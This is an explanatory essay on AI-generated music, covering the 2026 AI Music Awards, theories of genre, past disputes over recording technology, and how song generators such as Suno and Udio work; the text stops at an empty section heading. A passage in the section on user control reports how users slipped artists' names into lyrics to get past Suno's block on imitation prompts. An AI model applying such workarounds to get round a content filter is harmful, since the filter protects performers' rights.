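# The case for AI music as its own creative category, and the 2026 AI Music Awards

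## The first AI Music Awards and what was claimed there

The AI Music Awards are prizes for AI songs, which people make at least partly with generative artificial intelligence. This is software that learns from many existing examples to produce new text, images or sound. The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), a company, held the first ceremony on Friday 13 November 2026 at The Mayan, a historic concert hall and nightclub in downtown Los Angeles. Lawrence (2026), reporting from the event for the AI music newsletter Zinstrel in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*, counts 20 awards on stage and six more the day before at a conference, the SIQA Summit. The main winner was Xania Monet, an R&B singer with a generated voice and image, who won artist, song and album of the year.

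Presenters and winners at the awards argued that AI music is part of a new genre, and that making it takes real artistry as well as hours of prompting to get the right sound (Richwine and Ross, 2026, *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators*, Reuters). However, record labels have sued AI companies for training their models on copyrighted works without permission, which the companies say US law allows. Musicians also fear that AI songs keep human performers from finding an audience and take work from producers, singers, engineers and songwriters.

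Calling AI music a genre is a strong claim. A genre usually groups songs by how they sound, as country and gospel do, and SIQA's own prize list kept those divisions, with separate awards for AI country, AI gospel, AI hip-hop and so on. The organisers' stated aim was narrower, according to Radio FG's preview, *IA : les artistes ont désormais leur cérémonie*. They wanted a stage where people who make music with AI would count as artists in their own right and not as technological curiosities. Someone could accept that aim and still reject the idea of a new genre, or accept both and still think that the tools depend on unlicensed copying.

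### Song generators, AI artists and the two copyrights

A song generator, such as Suno or Udio, is a model that turns a written description, lyrics or uploaded audio into a finished recording with vocals. The user's input is called the prompt, and "hours of prompting" means trying one prompt after another and listening to the results.

An AI artist is a named performer whose voice, and usually image, are generated by AI models. The person who runs the artist is its creator, and creators vary widely in how much they reveal about themselves. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet and designer from Mississippi, is openly the creator of Xania Monet. Jones writes the lyrics and generates the music with Suno, which is by far the most common choice. According to The AI Musicpreneur, a trade site, creators used Suno for 90.4% of the songs they submitted to SIQA's charts in the first quarter of 2026.

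Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026) profiles two other leading nominees. The woman behind the country singer Ava Bently made music from childhood until an operation in 2017 permanently damaged her vocal cords. She regained her speech but not her singing voice, and a rare heart condition later forced her to give up her job. She now writes lyrics and has a generated voice sing them. Nobody has publicly named the creator of Slime Dot, a rap and R&B act from Las Vegas. In May 2026, *GQ* South Africa wrote about Slime Dot as a real performer, then added a note that the artist was a digital avatar with an anonymous person behind it.

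A recorded song carries two copyrights, a distinction that matters throughout the dispute. The first covers the composition, which is the words and music, and the second covers the sound recording, which is the particular performance a listener hears. Songwriters and their publishers usually hold the first, and performers or their record label usually hold the second. A band that records a cover uses another writer's composition but makes a new recording.

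Jones says she wrote all of Monet's lyrics, which are part of the composition, while Suno generated the singing on the recording. Anyone asking who made an AI song, or what a generator's developers copied to train it, therefore has to consider the composition and the recording separately.

### The organiser and the vote

A group of artists, technologists, designers and developers founded SIQA in 2025, according to Interspace Music's *Sonic Intelligence Academy Launches World's First AI Music Charts*. SIQA is a company, despite the word "Academy" in its name, and the venture capital firm 1517 Fund backs it. Its first product was a pair of weekly charts, one for AI songs and one for AI covers, which began on 30 January 2026.

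SIQA's September press release, *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026), announced the ceremony together with a public register of AI songs and a phone app. Artists enter their songs in the register and disclose how they used AI. The app recognises a song from its sound, much as Shazam does, and shows which of SIQA's three classes of AI involvement it falls into. SIQA's slogan for all this is "Verified, Not Flagged". The idea is that artists declare their use of AI as a credential before a streaming service detects it and labels the track as suspect.

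The voters also came from the register. Lawrence explains that any artist SIQA had verified there could vote, but not for their own work. Richwine and Ross likewise report that AI artists who are SIQA members chose the winners.

The ban on voting for oneself removes the most obvious source of bias, but the voters were all people who make AI songs and had signed up with SIQA, the company giving the prize. SIQA had announced the register only nine weeks before the ceremony, and the community it draws on is fairly small. The AI Musicpreneur counts 828 artists who submitted songs to the charts in the first quarter of the year. A win therefore shows the approval of other people who make AI songs. That approval has value, and many prizes are based only on the approval of peers, but session musicians or songwriters with doubts about AI had no vote unless they also made AI songs.

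### The results

Viply counted 72 musical projects competing in 25 categories. Lawrence reports 20 awards and another six, which makes 26, one more than Viply's number of categories. The extra one may be the SIQA Visionary Award, which went to the musician and producer will.i.am. Ava Bently and Slime Dot led the nominations with six each, and Monet had five. The table gives the main winners as Lawrence reports them.

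| Prize | Winner | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Artist of the Year | Xania Monet | |
| AI Song of the Year | Xania Monet | "How Was I Supposed To Know?" |
| AI Album of the Year | Xania Monet | *Unfolded* |
| AI Producer of the Year | DJ Shawn Q | |
| Best AI R&B Artist | Xania Monet | |
| Best AI R&B Song | Olivia B Moore | "Love Notes" |
| Best AI Hip-Hop Artist and Song | Slime Dot | "Big Slime" |
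| Best AI Country Artist and Song | Ava Bently | "Back to Tennessee" |
| Best AI Gospel Artist | Aria Blu | |
| Best AI Gospel Song | Sheena Taylor | "I Denounce You Satan" |
| Best AI Rock/Alt Artist | Rebel Redeemed 316 | |
| Best AI Collab | DJ Shawn Q and J. Frequency | "No chains left" |
| Best AI Music Video | Solomon Ray | "Seated" |
| Best Human+AI Hybrid Song | Aries Ivory, featuring Eric Bellinger | "Influence" |
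| Best AI-Assisted Song | The Second Voice | "Let Me Be" |

The reports disagree about when Monet won the album prize. In their Reuters report, Richwine and Ross count it among Friday night's top awards, while Lawrence places it at Thursday's summit. Thursday seems more likely because Lawrence lists the two days' awards separately, and Richwine and Ross do not mention the summit.

"Influence" won as a Human + AI hybrid, SIQA's class for songs sung by an AI copy of the artist's own voice. The song is by Aries Ivory, the AI project of Grammy-winning R&B songwriter Eric Bellinger. Earlier in the year, however, SIQA's chart had listed it as AI-assisted, the company's term for work that people direct and AI tools enhance. Either SIQA reclassified the song or the line between the two classes is not very firm.

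The show had problems typical of a first event. Rain drove the red carpet indoors, and videos started without sound. The hosts, the actor GioVanni Watson and the podcaster Lana Hout, filled long gaps between segments and once announced a presenter who was not in the room. The show ran late, and a queue for The Mayan's regular club night formed outside. When Jones accepted the award for song of the year, closing music drowned out most of the speech.

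Lawrence thought the performances were the strongest part of the night. They bear on the argument because an AI artist has no body to put on a stage, so the creators found different ways to present their work. Olivia B Moore introduced "Love Notes" with a poem, spoke over the recording without singing or miming while a dancer performed it, and then gave the audience handwritten love notes. For "Influence", one performer played Aries Ivory while Bellinger sang live over the track. John Victor sang in person in front of videos of his AI counterpart, Chaisen Hale. Slime Dot's creator stayed hidden, and a recorded video showed the avatar accepting its prizes.

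### Who had a stake in the outcome

SIQA runs the charts that rank AI songs, the register that certifies them and the prize that honours them. All three become more valuable if the music business treats AI songs as a separate category. The company therefore has a stake in the dispute, and its awards cannot settle whether the category deserves to exist.

When the charts began, SIQA said it was independent of the major labels, the streaming services and AI companies. *AI music now has its own "Billboard charts"* (Wieduwilt, 2026) quotes its description of itself as "a neutral, standards-focused institution". The sponsorship of the awards qualifies that claim a little, because SIQA credits a group of music and technology companies, and the only one it names, Deepgram, is an AI company. But Deepgram supplies voice technology for conversational software to more than 1,300 firms, and the announcement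 does not connect it with song generators. Sponsorship by a song generator such as Suno would have been much harder to reconcile with SIQA's claim of independence.

Monet, the event's most decorated act, and will.i.am, who received its only honorary award, also shared a business partner. The music company Hallwood Media signed Monet in 2025 and represents will.i.am. Boardroom's *Xania Monet's $3 Million Record Deal Sparks AI Music Debate* puts the value of Monet's contract at $3 million, but Lawrence says only that the bidding reportedly reached that sum.

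Romel Murphy, another ally of Monet's campaign, presented the award for best AI country artist. Murphy, chief executive of the company dai+drm, had taken Monet's music to radio stations, and SIQA had billed Murphy as a speaker at the summit. Since September, SIQA had also been advertising live performances that the creators of several AI artists, including Monet, would direct.

The vote can be explained without these ties. Monet was the best-known act in the running, and "How Was I Supposed To Know?" had already made Monet the first known AI artist to reach a Billboard radio chart. The voters also didn't simply copy SIQA's rankings. The AI Musicpreneur reports that the gospel act Thompsxn Therapy topped SIQA's song chart for seven weeks in a row early in 2026, but Lawrence's account doesn't list the act among the winners. The ties matter more for how the field looks from outside, because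 AI music is still small and the same few people and companies rank the songs, promote them, vote on them and present the awards.

### An earlier prize for AI songs

Richwine and Ross call the event the first AI Music Awards ceremony in the United States. That wording is safer than a broader claim to be first, because the Future Sound Awards launched in 2025. The World AI Creator Awards, a venture of the subscription platform Fanvue, launched them in partnership with the streaming service SoundCloud and TwoShot, an AI music-making platform. Their organisers, too, called them the first global, mainstream awards for AI music, and one judge hoped they would grow into the Grammys of the field.

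The Future Sound Awards was a contest open to anyone over 18. Under the entry rules in Fanvue World AI Creator Awards' *The Grammys for AI music* (2025), entrants could submit a track in any genre or language between 1 and 22 July 2025, provided they had made it with TwoShot's software. TwoShot and Audible Magic, a company that identifies copyrighted recordings, were to check every entry, and the organisers would disqualify any that contained copyrighted material. The check applied to the audio of the finished track and did not cover the material developers had used to train the model.

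MusicRadar's *And the award for best AI song of the year goes to…* reports that judges scored each track's vocals, lyrics, beat and authenticity, and that the organisers combined those scores with plays on a SoundCloud chart. Three winners were to share $10,000.

Scott Templeman, a producer in Washington DC who records as Sword For Hire, won the top prize. MusicRadar's *I wanted a song Whitney Houston would be proud to sing* describes the winning track, "Sweetest Illusion", as 1990s-style R&B that he composed and produced entirely with AI.

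Bang Premier's *Whitney Houston inspired winner of world's first AI awards for music* lists four judges for this contest, including TwoShot's founder, Tobi Akinyemi, and Fanvue's head of AI, Narcis Marincat. Half the panel came from companies behind the prize, and one judge's product was the only tool entrants could use. SIQA's awards were broader, covering several genres. They went to songs that already had listeners, and the judges were makers of AI songs.

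## How earlier tools and styles won recognition in music, 1930 to 2022

People who want AI songs to have their own category could be asking for a genre, an art form or an administrative class. A genre, such as country, is a kind of music that players and listeners recognise and bring expectations to. An art form or medium, such as film, is a way of making works from particular materials. An administrative class, such as a chart or a prize, exists because an organisation decided to have one.

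An administrative class is by far the easiest kind to get. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, cut its prizes from 109 to 78 for 2012, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Grammy*. Its biggest change was to stop separating male from female soloists, and duos and groups from collaborations, although the music itself was the same as before. Such classes can still affect sales. Once record shops began promoting Grammy nominees and winners, the winners sold more albums.

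The case for AI music as a new medium is harder to make. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artistic Medium* explains that critics look at what an art form's works consist of to find standards for judging them, as they have done for films, comics and video games. Philosophers who write about art forms add that the maker must exploit the material for artistic effect, so a coffee mug can be ceramic without being ceramic art. On this view, a generated track that passes for ordinary R&B would be weak evidence of a new medium.

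Genres have their own standards. Malone points out in *The Ontology and Aesthetics of Genre* that a film can be good without being a good example of its genre, because a comedy and a horror film succeed in different ways. This raises the question of whether a song can be good as an AI song in a way that differs from being good R&B or gospel.

### How genres form

The Italian musicologist Franco Fabbri gave the best-known definition in the early 1980s. A genre, for Fabbri, is a set of real or possible musical events that follow socially accepted norms. Merlini (2020), in *A Critical (and Interdisciplinary) Survey of Popular Music Genre Theories*, lists the five kinds of norm:

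- technical and formal norms, about how people play and write the music
- semiotic norms, about what it means and how to interpret it
- behavioural norms, about how artists should act, including towards their audience
- social and ideological norms, about who the music is for and what it stands for
- economic and legal norms, about how people produce it and under what rules

Critics found the scheme too rigid. The sociologist Simon Frith objected that genres keep changing, and that audiences punish musicians who follow the rules too closely as well as those who break too many. In *Some hints from my approach to the problem*, Fabbri later shortened his definition of genre to music events regulated by "conventions accepted by a community", which excludes written rules that everyone ignores.

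AI music could qualify as a genre more easily under this definition than under one based on sound alone. Shared habits about avatars, prompting and disclosure could count as genre conventions if a community follows them.

The sociologist Jennifer Lena emphasizes the community even more. In an interview for The Society Pages' *Banding Together*, Lena describes four forms a genre can take. It often begins as an avant-garde, a small circle of people who may not think of themselves as making music. Some circles grow into local scenes, with clubs and small labels. A few scenes attract outside sponsors and become industry-based pop. When the pop audience moves on, traditionalists may try to preserve the music as it was in the scene. Lena and the sociologist Richard Peterson developed this scheme by comparing 60 kinds of American music, two-thirds of which began as avant-gardes.

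AI music doesn't fit the usual route very well, because its organiser set up charts, a register and a prize within two years of being founded. That need not disqualify it, since Lena, as Merlini notes, also found genres that began inside the industry, such as cool jazz and nu metal.

"World music" is an even clearer example of a label that came before its genre. *Music Genres as Historical Individuals* (Magnus, Malone and Polite, 2025) recounts how independent record companies devised the term at a meeting in 1987 to sell records that fitted none of their existing headings. The musicians had not set out to make world music, because the idea did not yet exist. Radio shows, shop sections and fans followed, and in time it worked as a genre.

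Magnus and colleagues conclude that social practices hold a genre together. Someone nominates a work for the genre, and the community accepts it or doesn't. "My Favorite Things" was a show tune until a 1964 Christmas album added sleigh bells and other performers took it up as a Christmas song. The vocal group Pentatonix put Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" on a Christmas album in 2016, but most listeners still don't consider it a Christmas song. An awards ceremony is also a nomination in this sense, and its success depends on whether people beyond the ceremony accept it.

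### What places a song in a category

In his 1970 essay "Categories of Art", the philosopher Kendall Walton asked which category we should perceive a work in, since the category changes what we see or hear. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, retells Walton's main example, an imaginary society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that bulge in various ways. We find Picasso's flat picture violent and dynamic, but people there might find it cold and lifeless, because they would see the figures as standard in every guernica and the flatness as the artist's choice.

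In Walton's terms, flatness is a standard feature of paintings because it helps make a work a painting. Colour is a variable feature, which doesn't affect whether a work is a painting. An object sticking out of the canvas is contra-standard because it counts against the work being a painting.

*An Institutional Theory of Art Categories* (Sen, 2022) sets out four considerations that help to make a category the correct one for a work. The work should have many of the category's standard features and few contra-standard ones. It should seem better when we perceive it as belonging to that category. The artist should have intended or expected it to be perceived that way, and the society in which it appeared should already have recognised the category.

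Walton wanted categories that people can perceive in the work itself. Savčić explains that the category of etchings failed this test because the word refers to a method of production, but the category of pictures that look like etchings passed. "AI song" also refers to a method, so Walton's original test would allow at most a category of songs that sound AI-made.

Walton loosens this somewhat in *Aesthetic Properties*, looking back on the essay after fifty years. He accepts that people can often see that a picture is an etching, though they can also be wrong, as when a computer generates music that sounds like Brahms. He adds that how a work was made can affect its correct category even when nobody perceives it. Knowing that a voice is synthetic might therefore properly change how we hear a song.

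Savčić applies the four considerations to images by AICAN, a system whose training penalised it for copying established styles. The images belonged to no recognised category, and no artist had intended them to belong to one, so Savčić would class them as aesthetic objects, like attractive things in nature, rather than artworks. But the argument covers only images that no human artist had altered, so it doesn't apply to a creator like Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics and has intentions about how people should hear them.

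Artists' intentions don't settle which category a work belongs to either. Sen notes that listeners class Portishead as trip-hop, one of those labels that artists never intended or openly rejected. Sen compares choosing a category to a couple choosing where to go on a date. Each has a favourite place, but both would rather go somewhere together than split up. Critics likewise prefer different ways of hearing a new work, but they gain from settling on one because they can then discuss the work together. I think this account fits the history best, because unions, prize committees and listeners were often arguing about how to treat something before there was a settled way to do so.

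### Recorded music, 1929 to 1948

After *The Jazz Singer* (1927) brought synchronised sound to the cinema, theatres no longer needed musicians to accompany films. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) responded in late 1929 with newspaper advertisements. Time's *Weber v. Robots* describes one in which a robot plucks a harp while a muse weeps and a dog howls. The union spent half a million dollars, which Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* estimates at about $9 million in 2025 money.

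In 1930 the union also founded the Music Defense League, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. Readers could join by mailing in a form from the newspaper, and by March an advertisement put the membership at 1,785,229, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul*. The League made little difference, since signing a form took little effort and the same public loved talking pictures.

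Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a cinema trade paper, reported that 5,000 theatre musicians had already lost their jobs, while the president of the musicians' union, Joseph Weber, told Time that 10,000 were out of work. The union had about 30,000 members in theatre orchestras. By these figures, between a sixth and a third of them lost their jobs within roughly two years, and the orchestras never came back.

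In the union's next big campaign, which began in August 1942, members refused to make commercial records until the companies agreed to pay into a fund for musicians. Decca gave in after a year, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. The fund paid players to give free public concerts. A second strike, in 1948, ended with a similar fund under an independent trustee. The union failed to stop recording, but it won a share of the proceeds for some of the musicians recording had hurt.

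Recorded music became a medium rather than a genre, and eventually the normal medium for popular music. The Grammys, which began in 1959, are prizes for recordings, and since 1972 US federal law has given new sound recordings their own copyright. Live performance, the older practice, ended up with the special label, and the musicians' union was already calling it "Living Music" in 1930.

### Synthesizers, 1982

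Early in 1982 the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizers in place of an orchestra. That May the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesizers, drum machines and other devices that could imitate conventional instruments. The national union never adopted the ban. It would have been hard to enforce, since the Human League had reached number one the previous Christmas with a record made almost entirely on such machines.

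Prize committees recognized synthesizer music in existing categories rather than creating one for the instrument. Wendy Carlos's *Switched-On Bach*, an album of Bach played on a Moog synthesizer, won three Grammys in 1970, all in the classical field. Meanwhile, musicians built new styles around the synthesizer. Magnus and colleagues mention Krautrock and New Romanticism, which used synthesizers and gave the guitar a smaller role.

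Synth-pop took its name from the synthesizer, which makes it perhaps the best precedent for a genre called AI music. But listeners know synth-pop by its sound, and using synthesizers didn't make Manilow a synth-pop act. Dance and electronic music didn't get their own Grammy categories until 1998 and 2005.

It is hard to say how many string and horn players lost work to synthesizers, because budgets and tastes were changing at the same time. The branch's fear was reasonable, but there is no count of these job losses like the one for theatre musicians.

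### Drum machines, sampling and rap, 1979 to 1991

Rap predates the machines people now associate with it. Lena traces it to teenagers in Brooklyn and the South Bronx who threw house parties in the 1970s. They liked the instrumental breaks in disco and R&B records, and DJs extended these breaks by using two copies of a record, returning to the start of the break on one while the other played.

Sen says the Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" (1979) needed more than a place in an existing category. The record used hardly any of the new technology, since studio musicians replayed the groove of Chic's "Good Times". Drum machines became central with records such as Afrika Bambaataa's "Planet Rock" (1982). Cheaper digital samplers, which record a snippet of sound and play it back on demand, spread later in the decade.

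The Recording Academy gave its first rap Grammy in February 1989, to DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince for "Parents Just Don't Understand". It did not televise the award, and the winners and several other nominees boycotted the ceremony. *Billboard* started a rap singles chart the next month. By then rap had had a community for over ten years and hit records for most of a decade. The award recognized rap as a style, and there was still no Grammy for drum machines or sampling.

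Rap's recognition as a genre didn't settle whether sampling was lawful. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using part of a Gilbert O'Sullivan song without permission, and record companies then began routinely clearing samples.

Licensing did not necessarily help the musicians on the old records either. Clyde Stubblefield played the drum break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", one of the most sampled passages in music, but he held neither of the track's two copyrights and got almost nothing when others reused the break.

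### Auto-Tune, 1997 to 2022

Auto-Tune, which Antares Audio Technologies released in 1997, moves a sung note to the nearest pitch in a chosen scale. Most listeners won't notice it on a gentle setting, but on the fastest setting the voice jumps between notes and sounds robotic, as in Cher's "Believe" (1998). The song's producers at first told an interviewer they had used a different device, apparently to protect their method.

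"Believe" won the Grammy for best dance recording in 2000. Opposition came later, after the rapper and singer T-Pain had made the robotic effect fashionable. In 2009, members of the band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to the Grammys in protest, and Jay-Z released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)". Neither had much effect on Auto-Tune's use. By 2022 pitch correction was routine in pop and the audible effect was common in rap, but Auto-Tune had no major chart or Grammy of its own, which makes it the clearest case of a tool being absorbed into existing categories. It also didn't replace any obvious group of musicians, because recordings that used it still needed a singer.

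### What the older tools left to musicians

The new genres that won recognition sounded distinct to listeners and had a community that already cared about them. None of these tools earned a category just by being new or by taking skill to use. The early hostility was a poor guide to artistic value, but fears of job losses were sometimes justified. Recorded film music put thousands of theatre musicians out of work, though almost nobody now considers it illegitimate.

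A song generator takes over more of the work than most of these tools did. A synthesizer player chooses the notes, someone has to program a drum machine, and a producer who samples a record decides what to take and what to build around it. A generator can supply the melody, arrangement and voice together. Recorded film sound also replaced a whole orchestra, but musicians had played on the recordings. A generated song may involve no performances other than those in the training data.

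Typing one line and accepting the result is the extreme case. Many creators contribute more, such as their own lyrics or a recording of their own singing, and the comparison with earlier tools is stronger for them. Even so, rap had its parties and its way of using records before samplers, whereas most of the winners in Los Angeles worked in existing genres.

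## How song generators work and what their users do, 2023 to 2026

A song generator returns a finished recording whether the user types a one-line description or supplies a page of lyrics and a sung melody, so listeners can't tell from the recording how much the user contributed. The user's contribution depends on what the software fills in by default and which of those things the user chose instead.

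### Turning sound into code and back

Digital audio is a list of numbers, tens of thousands for every second of sound, and a model that generated them one by one would be very slow. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains that most systems work instead on a much shorter code. An encoder compresses a recording into this code, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from it. Developers train the two together on real recordings until the rebuilt sound is close to the original.

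One example is MusicGen, an instrumental generator that Meta released in 2023. Its encoder takes in 32,000 numbers a second and cuts them into frames of 640, which makes 50 frames a second. It describes each frame with four code numbers, or tokens, each of which points to one entry in a table of 2,048. A second of music therefore needs 50 × 4 = 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip needs 6,000. Identifying one of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, so the tokens take 200 × 11 = 2,200 bits a second, compared with 512,000 for the same sound as ordinary 16-bit audio.

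The first of the four tokens gives a rough approximation of the frame, and the other three correct it. For the first token, the encoder picks the table entry closest to the frame. It then subtracts that entry, picks the closest match to what remains for the second token, and repeats the process for the other two. Without the last corrections, the music is coarser but still recognisable.

### Predicting or denoising the code

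To make new music, developers train another model on the codes of many existing recordings. *SongGen* (2025) describes one method, which uses a transformer, the kind of neural network most chatbots use to write text. The transformer predicts the next audio tokens from the earlier ones, the lyrics and a text description. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a different song each time, which gives users a reason to keep trying. Once the sequence is complete, the decoder turns it into sound.

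The other main method is diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to the codes of real recordings, and the model learns to remove it. To make a song, the software starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the lyrics and style description. Each step updates the whole song at once, so diffusion can be fast. The model in *DiffRhythm* (2025) makes songs of up to four minutes 45 seconds in ten seconds, using only lyrics and a style prompt. But a diffusion model needs more help to put each word in the right place, because it doesn't work through the lyrics in order.

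Several of the newest systems combine the two. One model writes a rough plan of the song as tokens, and another fills in the detailed sound. Alibaba's Qwen-Music, for example, writes a vocal melody before it generates the rest. Its developers trained it on more than five million hours of audio. Modrzejewski and colleagues write that the developers report it matched the strongest closed commercial systems in their own blind tests with experts. A weakness of the two-model design is that the second model learns from clean plans but then has to work from the first model's imperfect ones.

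A phrase like "slow R&B" can steer these models because developers also train software to relate words to sound. The software in Google's MusicLM (2023) learned from 44 million recordings to turn a piece of music and its description into similar lists of numbers.

Many developers then tune the song model to listeners' preferences. The survey by Modrzejewski and colleagues includes 25 song systems that first came out in 2025 or 2026, and 11 of them were tuned this way. Listeners can recognise a dull melody or an unsteady voice more easily than a developer can define one. The tuning can also make the results less varied. Suno gives users free credits for rating other people's clips and tells them that the ratings improve its models. When a creator gets a polished track on the first attempt, some of the polish may therefore come from earlier listeners.

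Suno and Udio have not disclosed which of these methods they use. Neither company has published a technical report, and Modrzejewski and colleagues list the architecture and training data as undisclosed for every Suno version since March 2024 and every Udio version since April 2024. *From Clip to Composition* reports that David Ding, then Udio's chief executive, described the company's training set only as a large amount of good, publicly available music. The source of the recordings is now before the courts. Suno and Udio probably work much like the published systems, but outsiders can't check details such as how Suno changes one word of a song or how much of the rest it regenerates.

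### How users gained control

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) is the best record of early use of song generators. The researchers, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, collected 101,953 songs that people had published on Suno and Udio between May and October 2024. In Suno's basic mode at the time, a user described a song and the software wrote both the lyrics and the style tags. Suno's Custom mode let users enter their own.

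Users had good reason to write their own lyrics. Tom's Guide's *Suno just got a major upgrade* criticizes the machine-written ones as repetitive, with frequent references to neon and city lights.

Users also learned to put directions in square brackets among the lyrics. Most marked basic structure. Casini and colleagues counted 88,270 uses of "verse" and 65,342 of "chorus", but only 2,047 of "guitar solo". A few people specified chord progressions or exact durations. However, long strings of directions tended to have no effect, and the models sometimes sang them as lyrics.

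Words were a poor way to control some musical details. Suno's *What’s New*, the company's running list of features, warned that an early version of its v3 model struggled to follow requests for a particular key or tempo. During 2024 Suno added other ways to direct the result:

- Users could upload 6 to 60 seconds of audio, such as humming or a guitar part, and have the generator continue it.
- Covers kept a song's melody and changed its style, so someone could hum a tune and hear it as a country song.
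- Replace Section regenerated a passage of 10 to 30 seconds with new words or an instrumental break, and the user chose between two versions.
- Personas saved the voice and style of one song for use in others.

Suno also let users separate a song's vocals from its instruments. In June 2025 it raised the number of separate tracks, or stems, to 12, according to Suno's *A whole new level of creative control* (2025). The same update allowed uploads of up to eight minutes and added sliders, including one for how strange the result should be. Later that year Suno released Suno Studio, a browser-based editor for arranging and layering stems. Subscribers could then generate a drum part or a vocal line separately and build a song from the pieces, as a producer does with recordings.

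In August 2026 Suno gave Studio support for MIDI, a format that stores which notes to play and when. Users could now write notes themselves and use them as a prompt for new audio. In *Introducing Studio 2.0*, Phipps (2026) wrote that text prompts were good for inspiration but no substitute for playing a part on a keyboard or recording it with a microphone. Phipps manages the product and was promoting the new keyboard features, but the statement is still a notable concession from a company whose main product turns text into songs.

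Suno's current generation, v6, came out on 9 September 2026. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, describes three models. The main one is for paying subscribers and is meant to give reliable, polished results. Subscribers can also use v6-wild, which is less predictable, while v6-mini is faster and free. Users can ask in plain language for a gospel choir in the chorus, or change a single word and keep the rest of the song. They can also start from a photograph or a video. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, said the company would retire all its earlier models, as it had agreed to do in its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music, according to Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

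Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno still blocks prompts that ask for a known artist or song. In 2024 some users got around the block by putting names in the lyrics, such as "produced by bob marley and lee perry". Udio replaced artists' names with general descriptions. Casini and colleagues found 1,000 such replacements among 20,519 Udio songs, covering 703 artists. A request for Adele, for example, became a request for a passionate, sad female vocalist singing pop soul. Users could therefore still start from a human singer's style even when they couldn't request an imitation by name.

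Udio is still running. It makes about 30 seconds of music at a time, which users extend step by step, and in July 2026 it adopted copy protection for streams of its users' songs, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Google added its own generator, Lyria 3, to its Gemini assistant in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026).

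### How Telisha Jones makes Xania Monet's songs

Telisha Jones described her method to the journalist Gayle King on *CBS Mornings* in early November 2025. AfroTech reports that she starts with her own words, often from poems she has been writing since she was 24. She told King that the lyrics were "a hundred percent me" and came from her own life (quoted in Sithathu, 2025).

Jones then pastes the lyrics into Suno and adds prompts for instruments and tempo, according to Complex's *Xania Monet AI Creator Telisha Jones Defends Controversial ‘Artist’*. The AI Musicpreneur gives "slow tempo R&B" and "female soulful vocals" as example prompts, and Jones chose light guitars and heavy drums when she showed King the process. Suno generates the recording, and Jones decides what to release, which Sam Sylk's *Telisha Jones The Creator And Writer Behind A.I. Singer Xania Monet Speaks* calls curating the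 final product.

Monet's voice comes entirely from Suno, as the San Antonio Observer's *AI Controversy in R&B* points out. Jones created the avatar while teaching herself to use AI, according to MusicRadar's *Xania is an extension of me*.

The table sets out who or what seems to have determined each part of a typical Monet song.

| Part of the song | Who or what determined it | What her accounts leave unclear |
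|---|---|---|
| Words | Jones, often from her poems | Whether she rewrote lines after hearing Suno's versions |
| Melody | Apparently Suno | Whether she ever hummed or uploaded a tune |
| Harmony | Apparently Suno, within the style she asked for | Whether she turned down versions because of their chords |
| Arrangement | Suno, guided by her requests for instruments and speed | Whether she replaced sections or worked with separate stems |
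| Vocal performance | Suno, guided by her request for a soulful female voice | How she kept the voice consistent between songs |
| Mix | Apparently Suno | Whether an engineer worked on it afterwards |

The melody matters most here, because it belongs to the composition and Jones has described writing only the words. If Suno supplied the melody and chords, she and the model each contributed to the composition, and the model supplied nearly all of the performance. Jones could have had much more control over the music, since Suno already let users hum a melody and regenerate single sections. She doesn't say in her public accounts whether she used these tools.

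"How Was I Supposed To Know?" was already on the radio when Jones gave the interview, so Suno's voice models and v6 came too late to be used in the song. Her later songs may involve more of her own musical decisions.

Other people use Suno in much the same way. Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026) describes how a guest writer used it to set lyrics that had been in a notebook for thirty years. Ava Bently's creator also writes lyrics for a generated voice to sing. For these writers, the generator does the work of a composer, a band and a singer, whom few poets could afford to hire.

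### One-line prompts and models of a singer's own voice

Someone who types "a sad R&B song about losing a parent" and publishes the first result has chosen a subject, a mood and a genre. The generator has produced both the lyrics and the music, so the model would appear in every row of the table. The track might still sound as finished as one of Monet's.

In the KTH data, the software had written the lyrics from a description for 20,589 of the 81,434 Suno songs, or about a quarter. The other three-quarters include instrumentals and songs whose lyrics users had pasted in from elsewhere. Some of the pasted lyrics also came from chatbots, since the researchers found a group of songs whose lyrics contained a chatbot's apology for refusing a request. The share of songs whose users wrote the lyrics themselves was therefore below three-quarters, but the data don't show by how much.

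A language model can also write the prompt. In *TuneGenie* (2025), the user only has to name some favourite songs, and the model analyses them and writes a title, a style description and a lyrics prompt for Suno.

A singer can contribute much more through Voices, introduced in Suno's v5.5 in March 2026, which models the user's voice from a recording. Shulman (2026) explains in *Suno v5.5* that the user must also speak a random phrase so that Suno can check whose voice it is, and that nobody else can use the finished model. Suno's *What's New in v5.5* suggests that singers use it to try out new songs without a microphone or a studio. Subscribers can also tune a version of the generator to their style by uploading at least six of their own tracks.

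A voice model copies the tone of a real singer's voice. But unless the singer also uploads a sung guide, the generator still seems to control the phrasing of each line and which notes are held. So the singer's contribution to a particular performance may be smaller than it sounds. The same caution applies to SIQA's Human + AI hybrid class, because a copied voice alone is weak evidence of who wrote the song or shaped the singing.

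### How much time creators spend

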